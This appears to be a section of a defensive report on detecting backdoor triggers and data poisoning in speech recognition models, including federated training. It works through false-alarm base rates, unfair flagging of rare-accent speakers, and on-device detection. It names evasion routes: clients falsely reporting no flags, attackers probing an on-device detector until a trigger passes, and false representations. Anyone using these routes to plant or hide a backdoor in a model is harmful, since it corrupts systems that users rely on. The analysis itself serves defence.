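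No filter can recognise an environmental trigger by its sound alone. A dog's bark, for example, is harmless unless the model has learned to respond to it, so a program that flags every unusual noise will mostly flag harmless recordings. A detector that flags recordings whose transcripts change after denoising may also flag people with breathy, hoarse or very high voices more often, because the denoising program may treat parts of their voices as noise.

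### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of poisoned recordings and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest ones. It checks 100,000 recordings, of which 100 contain poison. It flags 95 of these, but also 999 of the 99,900 honest recordings. Out of 1,094 alarms, 91 percent are false. In general,

$$\text{share of false alarms} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pd}$$

where $p$ is the share of recordings with poison, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $d$ is the share of poisoned recordings that the detector finds. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would still leave about half the alarms false.

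Experiments usually include far more poisoned recordings than this. In the main test by Thebaud and colleagues, about 45 percent of the discarded recordings were not poisoned. With the same error rates and only 100 poisoned recordings in the collection, the figure would be 98 percent. SpeechGuard's mask would also be worse, because about 91 of the 100 flagged recordings it learns from in the example above would contain no trigger.

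Losing 1 percent of the training data matters little if the losses are spread evenly across speakers. But suppose 5 percent of the recordings come from speakers with a rare accent, and the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of these and 0.5 percent of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 1 percent, yet the small group accounts for about half of the false alarms.

Judging whole clients instead of single recordings would reduce false alarms but could treat speakers with the rare accent even worse. Suppose each client has 100 recordings and the server excludes any client with at least five flags. If errors are independent, this excludes about 0.02 percent of ordinary honest clients and 98 percent of honest clients with the rare accent. It would also catch nearly every attacker with 20 poisoned recordings if the flags are accurate. But if each client runs the detector and reports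 its own flags, an attacker can report none, and the rule will exclude only honest clients.

### Which detectors can work without collecting speech?

Transcript comparison is the easiest method to run on a user's device. It needs one extra transcription for each alteration, and the company can set the threshold on public recordings. SpeechGuard's detector can also run there but is slower. If it uses each of its 100 mixing recordings once, every command requires 100 more runs of the model. That may be acceptable for a small command model but probably not for a large recogniser on a phone. A detector that compares a teacher and a student would need room for two models.

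Running detection on the device gives attackers a copy of the detector. They could privately test triggers against it until one passes, and neither SpeechGuard nor the DINO defence reports results against an attacker who does this.

Once trained, the mask in SpeechGuard could run on the device. Collecting real triggered recordings to train it would reveal users' speech, so the company would have to make its own examples and guess which triggers an attacker might choose.

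An institution can cluster recordings without sharing them only if it has enough of its own. To cluster recordings from thousands of phones, the server would need either the recordings or their representations. Sending representations would give limited privacy, because the speech version of DINO was designed to capture who is speaking. A malicious client could also send false representations. The trusted execution environments in Apple's newer design might allow a program to cluster recordings that nobody at the company can read, but the recordings would still leave the phone. Clustering would suit the reserve set in REVERB-FL better, because clients have already given those recordings to the server. The server could check the set for false labels before retraining on it.

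If an alarm on a device is real, blocking that one recording still leaves the backdoor in the model. The company could then try to repair the model by fine-tuning it on the company's own speech data. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) uses this approach and reports good results for five models on two speech datasets.
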